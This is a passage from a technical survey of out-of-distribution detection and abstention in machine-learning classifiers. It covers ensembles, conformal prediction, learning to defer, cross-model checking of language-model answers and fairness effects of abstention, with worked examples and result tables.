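Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is unsuitable for detecting foreign inputs because more data reduce it. In Bayesian terms, the posterior distribution gives the probability of each setting of the model's weights, given the training data. As in-distribution data accumulate, the posterior narrows. In the limit, the model is certain of its weights and has no epistemic uncertainty about any input, including foreign ones. Low epistemic uncertainty therefore does not show that an input is familiar.

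This happens, for example, in a straight-line model y = wx plus noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the squares of the training inputs average 1. After n examples, the uncertainty about w has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so the uncertainty about the prediction at x is about |x|/√n. At x = 10, far outside most of the training inputs, this uncertainty is about 1 after 100 examples and 0.1 after 10,000. It shrinks even though there are no training examples at 10, because the model assumes that one line holds everywhere.

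Li and colleagues tested the effect with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They trained only a final linear layer on features from a network trained on ImageNet, and approximated the posterior over that layer's weights with a Gaussian (the Laplace approximation). As the training data increased, the posterior narrowed and detection worsened until it was close to that of a single classifier with fixed weights.

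They extend the conclusion to deep ensembles, which they regard as a fairly accurate approximation to the same posterior. This extension is less secure than the experimental result, because enough data determine every weight of a linear layer with fixed features, while a full network has far more freedom. Rocha and colleagues point out that a network with more weights than data has infinitely many settings that fit the training set exactly and disagree elsewhere. Unlimited pictures of cars and trucks would make all members agree about cars and trucks, but perhaps not about dogs. The linear experiment therefore does not show how much the disagreement about foreign inputs shrinks in a deep ensemble, which has to be measured separately.

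There is also a conceptual reply, that epistemic uncertainty is meant to measure how far the data leave the answer open, given a class of models, not whether an input belongs to a distribution. If the straight line does continue to x = 10, the model's confidence there is justified, and flagging the input would waste a good answer.

This reply works well for covariate shift but less well for semantic shift. Certainty that "truck" is a better label for a dog than "car" is useless when neither is right and none of the models can reject both. Accepting the reply also means giving up a use that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues intended from the start. They wrote that a network should be highly uncertain about inputs from a completely different dataset, and they tested their ensembles on classes that the networks had not learned.

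### A range of probabilities from a single network

A credal prediction replaces each probability with a range. The analyser might report that the probability of disease lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Strictly, the prediction is a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. One measure of epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. Several methods build the set from an ensemble, so they need a lot of computation.

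*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) computes upper and lower probabilities for each class from one trained network. The method treats a model as plausible if its likelihood (the probability it gives to the training labels) is at least a fraction α of the best achievable. For each class, it adds a constant t to that class's logit on every training example and finds the largest and smallest t that keep the model plausible. Adding these two values of t to the class's logit on a new input gives the upper and lower probabilities of the class.

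Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs allows shifts between −0.5 and 0.5 in the "cat" logit. An input with a 50% probability of "cat" then gets a range from 38% to 62%, while one at 99% gets a range from 98.4% to 99.4%.

Hofman and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and used the entropy difference to detect images from other datasets. The ensemble-based methods had slightly higher AUROCs but needed many networks, such as ten, whereas decalibration needs no extra training. Decalibration also works with large pretrained models that few users could retrain, such as CLIP, which matches images to text.

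The drawback of this saving is that the width of a range depends only on the network's logits for that input, because the permitted shifts are the same for every input. A confident mistake about a dog gets the same narrow range as an equally confident correct answer about a truck. With an ensemble, there is at least a chance that one member gives a different answer.

More training data also narrows these ranges. Near its peak, the log-likelihood falls by about Nvt²/2 when the logit shifts by t, where N is the number of training examples and v is the average of p(1 − p) for the class. With α fixed, the largest permitted shift therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as the uncertainty of the straight-line model did.

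### Disagreement compared with other detectors

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares ensemble disagreement with seven other detectors on an agent that controls a simulated lunar lander. The agent observes the lander's position, speed and tilt and decides which engine to fire. The benchmark introduces nine kinds of fault partway through the flights, including noisy sensors, delayed readings, a stuck engine control and changes in how the lander responds. The disagreement detector trains several models to predict the next state, each on its own bootstrap sample, and uses the variance of their predictions as its score.

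Some detectors' scores, including disagreement, rise toward the end of a flight even when nothing is wrong. The benchmark therefore compares scores after a fault with scores from the same point in a fault-free flight. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the nine faults.

| Detector | What it scores | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic ensemble (PEDM) | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 |
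| Time-series features | Unusual patterns in a recent window | 0.839 |
| Kernel density | Low density of the observation | 0.730 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Variance among predictions | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the observation | 0.705 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the familiar mean | 0.649 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Separation of neighbouring trajectories | 0.539 |
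| Cumulative sum | Accumulated deviation from normal | 0.495 |

Disagreement came fourth and was not the best detector for any kind of fault. PEDM, which came first, also uses an ensemble, but it waits for the next state and measures that state's distance from the closest prediction sampled from any member. If all members confidently predict the wrong state, their disagreement is low even though their error is high. The two ensembles also differ in other ways, so the gap of 0.154 is not due only to checking predictions against the actual next state, though one would expect that check to help.

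PEDM was the slowest to raise an alarm, with an average delay of 272 time steps compared with 132 for disagreement. The researchers set its threshold at the highest score it gave to any held-out normal transition, so the delay is due more to a high threshold than to a weak score. Mittag and colleagues present all these results as a demonstration of the benchmark, since they come from one simulated task and one trained agent. The advantage of checking predictions also depends on the setting. A lander's prediction can be checked within a fraction of a second, whereas a scan reader's may not be checked for months, if at all.

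### One language model scoring another's answer

If members fail together because they share data and an architecture, an obvious remedy is to compare models trained by different organisations. This is easy with language models, because many are freely available. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses one model to generate an answer and a second, the verifier, to score it. The verifier processes the question and finished answer once, without generating text, and computes the probability it would have given each token of the answer. The score, cross-model perplexity, is the verifier's perplexity on the answer, which is high when those probabilities are low.

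In their example, Llama-3-8B is asked when the United States entered the Second World War and confidently answers 1942. Qwen2.5-7B, the verifier, gives that token a low probability. If the probability were 0.02, the perplexity of a one-token answer would be 50, compared with 1.25 at a probability of 0.8. A second score, cross-model entropy, measures how unsure the verifier is, regardless of the answer given, by averaging the entropy of its predictions at the same positions.

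The tests used seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), trivia questions with and without a supporting passage (TriviaQA), and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). AUROC here is the probability that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, so it measures how well a method detects errors, not foreign inputs. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the generating model's own predictions. Results for some individual pairs follow.

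| Test | Generator | Verifier | Generator's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | OLMo-7B | Qwen-7B | 0.503 | 0.896 | 0.697 |
| MMLU | Llama-1B | Llama-3-8B | 0.654 | 0.817 | 0.679 |
| MMLU | Llama-1B | Qwen-7B | 0.654 | 0.786 | 0.634 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B | 0.859 | 0.772 | 0.875 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | Llama-1B | Llama-3-8B | 0.840 | 0.938 | 0.814 |
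| TriviaQA, no passage | Llama-1B | Qwen-7B | 0.840 | 0.738 | 0.806 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | 0.658 | 0.704 | 0.675 |

On MMLU, OLMo-7B's own entropy was no better than chance, but adding a second model of similar size as a verifier produced a strong signal. On trivia, the generator's own uncertainty was already informative, and adding a verifier sometimes made the signal worse.

The gains on mathematics were modest, possibly because perplexity averages over the whole answer. Suppose the verifier gives every token a probability of 0.9 except one wrong number, which gets 0.01. The wrong number raises the perplexity from 1.11 to 3.42 in a four-token answer, but only to 1.24 in a forty-token answer. An unusual but correct choice of words could easily cause such a small rise.

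The verifier could also write its own answer for comparison with the generator's. Gorbett and Jana report that this detects errors better than their scores do, and that semantic entropy, which samples one model repeatedly, does too. But both methods require generating text, which Gorbett and Jana estimate takes ten to a hundred times as much computation per question.

### What different models add, and how to measure it

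Gorbett and Jana conclude that differences in architecture matter more on MMLU than the verifier's greater ability, because the AUROC was uncorrelated with the accuracy gap between the two models (correlation 0.11, p = 0.72). But the lack of a correlation with ability doesn't show that architecture is the cause, and a test on about 15 pairs of models could easily miss a moderate effect. The table even gives slight evidence against their conclusion, since Llama-3-8B detected the errors of its smaller relative, Llama-1B, better than Qwen-7B did, both on MMLU and on trivia without a passage. On the trivia questions, Llama-3-8B was also more accurate than Qwen-7B (67% against 59%), so its greater ability may explain part of the difference there.

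Abe and colleagues also built ensembles from different image architectures and reached the same conclusions as for ensembles of a single architecture, which is another reason for caution about relying on varied architectures. But all of those networks had trained on the same images. Language models from different organisations also differ in their training data, which may matter more. They probably still learn from much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common on the web could appear in all of them.

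The value of a second model depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. The system flags a question when the models differ and otherwise returns their shared answer. Used alone, the first model answers 20% of the questions incorrectly.

If the models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the second model repeats about 13 of the first model's 200 mistakes. The system flags 347 questions, and 2% of the answers it returns are wrong. If the second model instead repeats 120 of the mistakes, gives a different wrong answer to 10 of those questions and answers the other 70 correctly, the system flags only 150 questions, but 14% of the answers it returns are wrong. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so accuracy alone cannot show how useful a pair will be.

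The raw rate of agreement doesn't show it either, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two models with independent errors that are each 95% accurate agree on about 90% of questions. A better measure subtracts the agreement that independence would produce. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with K options, the expected agreement is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(K − 1),

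and the excess, for an observed agreement c_obs, is (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp). It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical answers. For the pair that shares 120 mistakes, the observed agreement is 0.85 and the expected agreement 0.653, so the excess is 0.57. Part of any excess can come from questions that are hard for every model, so it helps to report separately how often two models choose the *same* wrong option when both are wrong. With four options, chance alone would give one in three, and the pair in the example does so on 120 of 130 questions.

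Both measures require questions with known answers. An operator can collect these for familiar kinds of input, but a low excess on familiar inputs does not guarantee that the models' errors will stay independent on an unfamiliar kind. Both models' training data may lack that kind of input.

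## Abstention: turning a score into a decision not to answer

Softmax scores, feature distances and disagreement all produce a number, and someone must choose the value at which the analyser abstains, either by declining the input or by passing it to someone else. C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and abstentions in character recognition in the 1950s.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the analyser's best answer to an input is right with probability p, the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Answering is at least as cheap as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, or

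p ≥ 1 − c.

The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each input, so applying the rule to each input separately also minimises the total. With c = 0.2, the analyser should answer only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. At p = 0.9, answering has an average penalty of 0.1, less than the 0.2 for abstaining. At p = 0.6, the average penalty for answering is 0.4, so abstaining is better. If c = 1, as in a test where "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining.

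The rule requires the true probability p, but an analyser supplies only its stated confidence. Suppose it states 0.9 on 1,000 inputs and is right on 60% of them. Because 0.9 is above the 0.8 threshold, it answers them all, and its 400 errors give a total penalty of 400. The penalty for abstaining on all 1,000 inputs would have been 200.

If an analyser's confidence is too high but still ranks inputs correctly, raising the threshold solves the problem. But no threshold helps if the analyser gives a confidence of 0.9 both to familiar scans that it reads with 95% accuracy and to unfamiliar scans that it reads with 60% accuracy.

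*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes selective calibration as an alternative, which rejects inputs where the gap between confidence and accuracy is likely to be large. It would reject an input with a stated confidence of 0.9 and a true accuracy of 0.6, but keep one where both are 0.6. This makes the stated confidences of the accepted answers more reliable, although many of those answers may still be wrong.

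### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

People often cannot put a number on c. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver. They instead let the user set the highest acceptable selective risk, then maximise coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse problem, in which the user fixes the coverage and minimises the risk.

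A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among the inputs an analyser answers (selective risk) against the share of inputs it answers (coverage). Suppose an analyser reads 1,000 held-out scans and its readings are ranked by confidence. The 500 most confident readings contain 5 errors, the next 300 contain 19 and the last 200 contain 76. Its selective risk is then 1% at 50% coverage, 3% at 80% and 10% at full coverage. A user who tolerates a 3% risk can let the analyser answer the 80% of scans on which it is most confident.

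However, the 3% might be lucky, and trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm allows for this. It sorts m labelled held-out inputs by confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds, which takes k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps. At each step, it counts the n accepted inputs and the e errors among them, and solves this equation for b:

Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^{n−j} = δ/k.

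The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors among n inputs if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than the solution b, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below δ/k. The algorithm therefore treats b as an upper bound on the risk. If b is below the user's target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Dividing δ by the number of steps ensures that all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

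If there are no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ/k. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.001, k is 13, and the algorithm needs 943 accepted inputs without an error to guarantee a risk below 1%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 93.5% accurate. They used about 5,000 images to choose thresholds and another 5,000 to test them, with δ = 0.001. For a target risk of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% wrong. The test risk never exceeded the reported bound.

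The reported bounds seem too low for these settings, though. At the 1% target, the selection sample had about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images, for which the equation gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%. This doesn't affect the theorem, but meeting the 1% guarantee would require a threshold that accepts fewer images.

The theorem also assumes that the held-out inputs and all later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose the classifier with a risk of 0.92% and a coverage of 78.6% receives 10,000 familiar images and 500 foreign ones, and answers 60% of the foreign ones. It makes 72 errors on familiar images and 300 on foreign ones, so its selective risk rises to 4.6%.

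### Training a network to abstain

A softmax threshold is applied to a network trained to answer every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) compare this to a student who revises all ten topics for an exam that requires answers on only five. Their network, SelectiveNet, is trained for a chosen coverage γ, the fraction of inputs it will answer, so training can focus on those inputs.

SelectiveNet has three outputs that share the same features. The prediction f(x) is the answer, and the selection value g(x), between 0 and 1, determines whether to give it. The third output, h(x), predicts the answer to every training input. The loss for f and g is

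Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) g(xᵢ) / Σᵢ g(xᵢ) + λ · max(0, γ − ḡ)²,

where ḡ is the average of g over the training inputs. The first term is the average loss, weighted by how strongly the network selects each input. The second is a penalty for coverage below γ, without which the network could select only the easiest inputs. Training minimises the average of this loss and an ordinary loss for h. Geifman and El-Yaniv found h essential, because otherwise the network settles on a subset of the inputs before it has learned good features.

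Coverage on new images can differ from the target. A network trained for 75% coverage answered 80.2% of the test images, while a softmax threshold set for 75% coverage on the training images gave 64.2% coverage on the test images. A final step therefore resets the threshold on g using held-out images, which need no labels. For 75% coverage, the threshold is the 25th percentile of g on those images.

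The table gives the selective risk in per cent after this correction.

| Test images | Coverage | Softmax threshold | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| House numbers | 95% | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| House numbers | 80% | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Cats and dogs | 80% | 0.68 | 0.35 |

The relative gains are sometimes large, but they involve few images. When classifying cats and dogs, SelectiveNet made about 14 errors in 4,000 answers, compared with 27 for the softmax threshold. The best results also generally require training a separate network for roughly the desired coverage.

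Some of this improvement may be possible with less effort. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) cites work by Cattelan and Silva, who found that softmax confidence can be "broken" and that normalising the logits significantly improves rejection. SelectiveNet also learns its selection function g from familiar inputs alone, so its training doesn't teach it to reject unfamiliar ones.

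### Deferring to a person

When an analyser abstains, a person often has to answer instead. Chow's constant c takes no account of how well that person would do on the particular input. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace c with the expert's probability of error. If every error costs 1 and asking is free, the best rule is to defer when

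max_y P(y | x) ≤ P(expert is right | x).

An analyser should defer to an expert when the expert is more likely to be right on that kind of input. An analyser with a 70% chance of being right should therefore answer if the expert is right on only 60% of such inputs, while one with a 95% chance should defer if the expert is right on 99%.

Consulting an expert usually takes time or money, so *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes a fee β in the loss for deferring. With β = 0.05, deferring to the 99% expert gives an average loss of 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, while answering gives 0.05, so the analyser should answer.

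Mozannar and Sontag train one network to do both jobs by adding an output for "defer". On a training example with the right label y, the loss is

−log p_y − 1[expert is right] · log p_defer,

where the indicator 1[·] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. If the expert is right with probability a, the loss is lowest when each label's output is P(y | x)/(1 + a) and the "defer" output is a/(1 + a). Choosing the largest output therefore applies the rule above. For example, if two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert is right 90% of the time, the outputs are 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, and the network defers.

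They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, whose answers were sampled from crowdworkers' labels for each image. The expert alone was 95.2% accurate. The network and expert together reached 96.3%, with the network answering 51.7% of the images at 99.2% accuracy and leaving the rest to the expert. A comparison method estimated the network's and the expert's confidence separately and used the answer from whichever was higher. It reached 95.1%, about the same as the expert alone, but consulted the expert less than half as often, on 20.5% of the images.

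Training also requires records of the expert's decisions, which normally cover familiar kinds of input. For an unfamiliar kind, there may be no data to estimate either side of the inequality. Agents that ask for help during a task can face the same difficulty, even though some come with proofs.

### Conformal prediction

An analyser can return a set of possible labels instead of choosing between one answer and none. Conformal prediction chooses the set so that it contains the right label at a specified rate. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier. It needs n labelled calibration examples not used in training, and a permitted miss rate α.

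1. For each calibration example, compute the score sᵢ = 1 − p_{yᵢ}(xᵢ), which is high when the classifier gives the right label a low probability.
2. Sort the scores and let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest.
3. For a new input x, return every label y for which 1 − p_y(x) ≤ q.

Suppose nine calibration scans have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95, and α is 0.2. Then q is the eighth smallest score, 0.70, so the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A scan with label probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 gets a set of two labels, and a scan with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 gets a set of one.

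The set contains the right label with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. Exchangeability makes the new example's score equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. With nine calibration scans, the score has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case it does not exceed q. The guarantee holds whatever the classifier's quality, although a poor classifier tends to produce large sets.

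Conformal prediction becomes an abstention rule if the analyser answers only when the prediction set contains exactly one label. However, the guarantee is an average over all sets and may not hold for the single-label sets alone. Suppose α, the permitted miss rate, is 0.1, and 1,000 scans produce 500 single-label sets and 500 larger ones. All 100 permitted misses could be in the single-label sets, which would make 20% of the answers wrong.

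A new kind of input breaks the exchangeability assumption. For example, its score may be far more likely to rank last than to have any other rank. Under semantic shift, the set cannot contain the right label. If the car-and-truck classifier gives a dog a 97% probability of "truck", the threshold above returns "truck" alone, which looks like a confident and well-supported answer.

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee held on familiar test images but failed when the image domain changed. It also failed when the researchers resampled familiar images to change how common each class was. This can happen because the guarantee does not apply to each class separately. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right label for 95% of common cases and 45% of rare ones. Overall coverage is then 90% if 10% of patients have the rare condition, but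 70% in a clinic where half do.

Losses can be much larger than that. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined prediction tasks on tabular data around the COVID-19 pandemic, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% on validation data, but from 12% to 100% at test time. Two statistical tests detected shift in every task, so here too, detecting shift did not distinguish the tasks where coverage collapsed from those where it held.

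### Repairs for shifted data

Several methods try to restore the guarantee, and they differ in what they must know about the shift.

| Repair | What it needs or assumes |
|---|---|
| Importance weights | How much more or less common each kind of input has become |
| Correction for label shift | Only the class frequencies have changed, and someone can estimate the new ones |
| Distributionally robust methods | A limit on the size of the shift |
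| Pseudo-labels | Unlabelled new inputs, and a limit on how far each class's features have moved |
| Optimal transport | Unlabelled new inputs |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The right answers to recent inputs |
| Recalibration | Labelled examples from the new setting |

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) reviews the first three approaches. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) object that existing repairs need prior information about the type of shift. They use unlabelled new inputs to estimate how much coverage has been lost, and then recover some of it.

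Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on new inputs by using the classifier's own guesses as labels. A wrong guess can make the classifier look better than it is, so they replace some guesses with random labels where the classifier is uncertain. In tests on digits and small photographs, this recovered some of the lost coverage but produced larger prediction sets.

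Adaptive conformal inference widens its prediction sets after they miss the correct answer and narrows them after they include it, so it needs prompt feedback. A hospital that learns the right diagnosis months later could not adjust the sets in time. In the COVID-19 study, the method restored average coverage under severe shift, but the sets became much less informative.

The same study cites a general result that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the calibration scores and the new scores. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.1, a 90% guarantee becomes 80%. But the scores depend on the correct labels, so an operator cannot measure the distance directly from unlabelled inputs.

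None of these repairs helps under semantic shift, because even a set containing every label would miss the right answer.

### Rejecting likely errors and outsiders together

An abstention rule should reject both familiar inputs that the analyser would probably get wrong and inputs from outside the training distribution. If people can review only 10% of the inputs, rejecting more of one kind means rejecting fewer of the other. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the best way to combine the two aims.

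Let c_in be the cost of rejecting a familiar input and c_out the cost of accepting a foreign one. A wrong answer to a familiar input costs 1 − c_in − c_out. Let P_in(x) and P_out(x) be the densities of familiar and foreign inputs, and p the probability of the most likely label, assuming that x is familiar. At a given x, accepting contributes

(1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(x) · (1 − p) + c_out · P_out(x)

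to the total cost, while rejecting contributes c_in · P_in(x). Dividing both by P_in(x) shows that the system should reject x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − p) + c_out · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in.

If c_out is 0, this is Chow's rule with rescaled costs. If c_in + c_out = 1, the label probability drops out and the rule uses only the density ratio. Between these extremes, the rule requires more confidence the more foreign the input looks. With both costs at 0.1, the system needs a confidence of 87.5% where the density ratio is 0 and 93.75% where it is 0.5, and it abstains at any confidence where the ratio exceeds 1.

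The two-score method of Li, Sha and colleagues would accept an input with a confidence of 90% and a ratio of 0.5 if it used separate thresholds of 87.5% for confidence and 1 for the ratio. The combined rule rejects this input because it considers the two moderate reasons for doubt together.

A fixed confidence threshold can accept an answer that is less likely to be right than one it rejects. Suppose a classifier can answer only "cat" or "dog", and the threshold is 80%. One input is a cat with probability 0.45, a dog with probability 0.05 and an unknown animal with probability 0.50. The classifier ignores the unknown animal, so its confidence in "cat" is 0.45/0.50 = 90%, and the threshold accepts an answer that has a 45% chance of being right. Another input is certainly a cat or a dog, and is a cat with probability 0.70. The classifier's confidence in "cat" is then 70%, so the threshold rejects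 the answer even though it is more likely to be right.

The density ratio is hard to obtain in practice because it depends on what the outsiders look like. Narasimhan and colleagues either substitute an existing OOD score for it or estimate it from a sample of unlabelled inputs that includes some outsiders. The table shows results for an ImageNet classifier that used existing scores. Each number is the area under a risk–coverage curve that counts accepted outsiders as errors, so lower is better.

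| Outsiders | Softmax | Combined rule, feature-length score | Combined rule, residual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 0.241 | 0.337 | 0.145 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.234 | 0.257 | 0.170 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.270 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.333 | 0.378 |

The rule is optimal only if its inputs are accurate. The rule clearly beat softmax on some kinds of out-of-distribution input when it used the residual score, but did worse on others. When it used the feature-length score, it did worse than softmax on all eight test sets in the study.

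The version trained on a sample of out-of-scope inputs often did best when the out-of-scope inputs in the test came from the same source. When they came from a different source, the versions that used existing scores often did better. As with outlier exposure, it helps to know what the out-of-scope inputs will look like.

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) compares how likely an input is among those the classifier gets right with how likely it is among those the classifier gets wrong, instead of separating familiar inputs from foreign ones. This matches the aim of catching errors, but it requires an estimate of what the wrongly answered inputs look like, including kinds that have not yet appeared.

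### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstaining can lower average risk while concentrating the remaining errors in one group of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the right label. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

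Accuracy improved on average in all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results varied:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy for this group fell.
- On the X-rays, online comments and pictures of birds, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when coverage fell to 50%, while accuracy for the next-lowest group rose from 77% to 95%. The gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

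Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the confidence when an answer is right and the negative of the confidence when it is wrong. At a threshold τ, the analyser answers correctly if the margin is at least τ, answers wrongly if it is at most −τ, and otherwise abstains. Suppose each group's margins follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. In a group with a mean margin of 1, accuracy without abstention is 84%, and a threshold of 1 raises it to 96%. In a group with a mean margin of −0.25, accuracy starts at 40% and the same threshold lowers it to 32%, because most of the confident answers are wrong.

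They also compared each classifier with a reference that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads its abstentions evenly across groups. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the lowest-accuracy group. Training for similar accuracy across groups largely solved the problem, and abstention then improved accuracy for every group. However, this training requires knowing each training example's group.

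Deferral can also widen the gap in error rates between groups. In a test by Mozannar and Sontag, a classifier that detects hateful or offensive tweets wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets. The difference in rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. A system that chose between them by confidence had a difference of 0.449. When the expert made more errors on the other tweets, the combined system's difference was 0.151. Testing the classifier and the expert separately for fairness therefore does not show how fair the combined system will be.

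### When one part of a system abstains

A system that combines several parts must also handle cases where one of them returns no answer. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, studied a system they had built to detect AI-generated images. Its three detectors produce five scores, three of which come from versions of one detector, AIDE. A set of decision trees combines the scores into a probability that the image is AI-generated. If a detector fails, the system records its score as missing.

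No detector abstained on any of the 2,080 test images, partly because none had a rule like Chow's for declining uncertain inputs. They could abstain only through a technical failure, such as an unreadable file. Singh and colleagues therefore constructed 14 awkward inputs, two of which caused some detectors to fail.

| Image | Scores missing | Remaining scores | System's output | Output with the repair |
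|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 pixel | 4 of 5 | 0.019 | 0.9985 | Abstains |
| 4096 × 3 pixels | 3 of 5 | 0.282, 0.225 | 0.9991 | 0.2535 |

In both cases, every remaining score indicated a real image, but the system gave a probability close to 1 that the image was AI-generated. When a score is missing, each tree that uses it follows a default branch. The training data contained no examples with missing scores, so these defaults had no sound basis. With all five scores missing, the trees gave a probability of 0.9995. The system attached a warning that some detectors had failed, but the probability beside it was badly wrong.

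The repair is a quorum rule: the system abstains unless detectors with at least two different architectures return a score. If enough do but some scores are missing, the system averages the remaining scores and bypasses the trees. It abstains on the one-pixel image because only one architecture returned a score. The 4096 × 3 image passes the quorum because two architectures returned scores, and the averaging corrects the result.

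Counting architectures rather than scores matters because the three AIDE scores share a preprocessing step and failed together on both images. AIDE alone could satisfy a rule that required any two scores. Because scores can fail together, a test that deletes them at random understates the danger. When Singh and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of the scores from a version of the system refitted to the test faces, accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 93.8%.

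The evidence for the repair comes from two constructed images and one system, so it does not show how often such failures occur in use. The quorum rule also cannot help when every detector returns a wrong score. On 80 screenshots in the test, all the detectors returned scores, none did detectably better than chance, and the combined system was right on half of the images.

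## What can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions

Thresholds set on held-out data and conformal sets carry guarantees only while new inputs follow the same distribution as the labelled ones. A signal of whether an input is in-distribution matters most when that assumption fails, so theorists have also looked for guarantees that cover inputs unlike any in the training data. These guarantees require other assumptions, about where out-of-distribution inputs can occur or about which rule determines the correct answers.

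### Rejecting outsiders of an unknown kind

In the usual formal version of the problem, a learner receives samples from the in-distribution D_in and must choose a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs. It then faces the mixture

(1 − α) D_in + α D_out,

in which a share α of the inputs come from an outsider distribution D_out that it has never sampled. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether any algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as its samples accumulate. In ordinary supervised learning, such a guarantee can hold for every possible distribution. Fang and colleagues prove that in OOD detection it cannot.

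One obstacle is overlap between D_in and the distribution of outsiders. Suppose D_in is N(0, 1) and half of all inputs are outsiders. If the outsiders follow N(2, 1), the best rule rejects everything above 1 and errs on 15.9% of inputs. If they follow N(−2, 1), the best rule rejects everything below −1, with the same error. The learner sees only samples from D_in, which have the same distribution in both cases, so it must use one rule for both. Accepting only inputs between −1 and 1, for example, gives an error of 23.7% in either case, and more samples from D_in cannot reduce it.

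Detection can remain impossible even when D_in and D_out never produce the same input. Fang and colleagues show that in that case, for rules that a fully connected neural network can compute, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so the theorem does not imply that a practical number of samples is enough. They also show that detection is learnable for images when those from D_out clearly differ from those from D_in in both content and style. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

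### How much separation is enough

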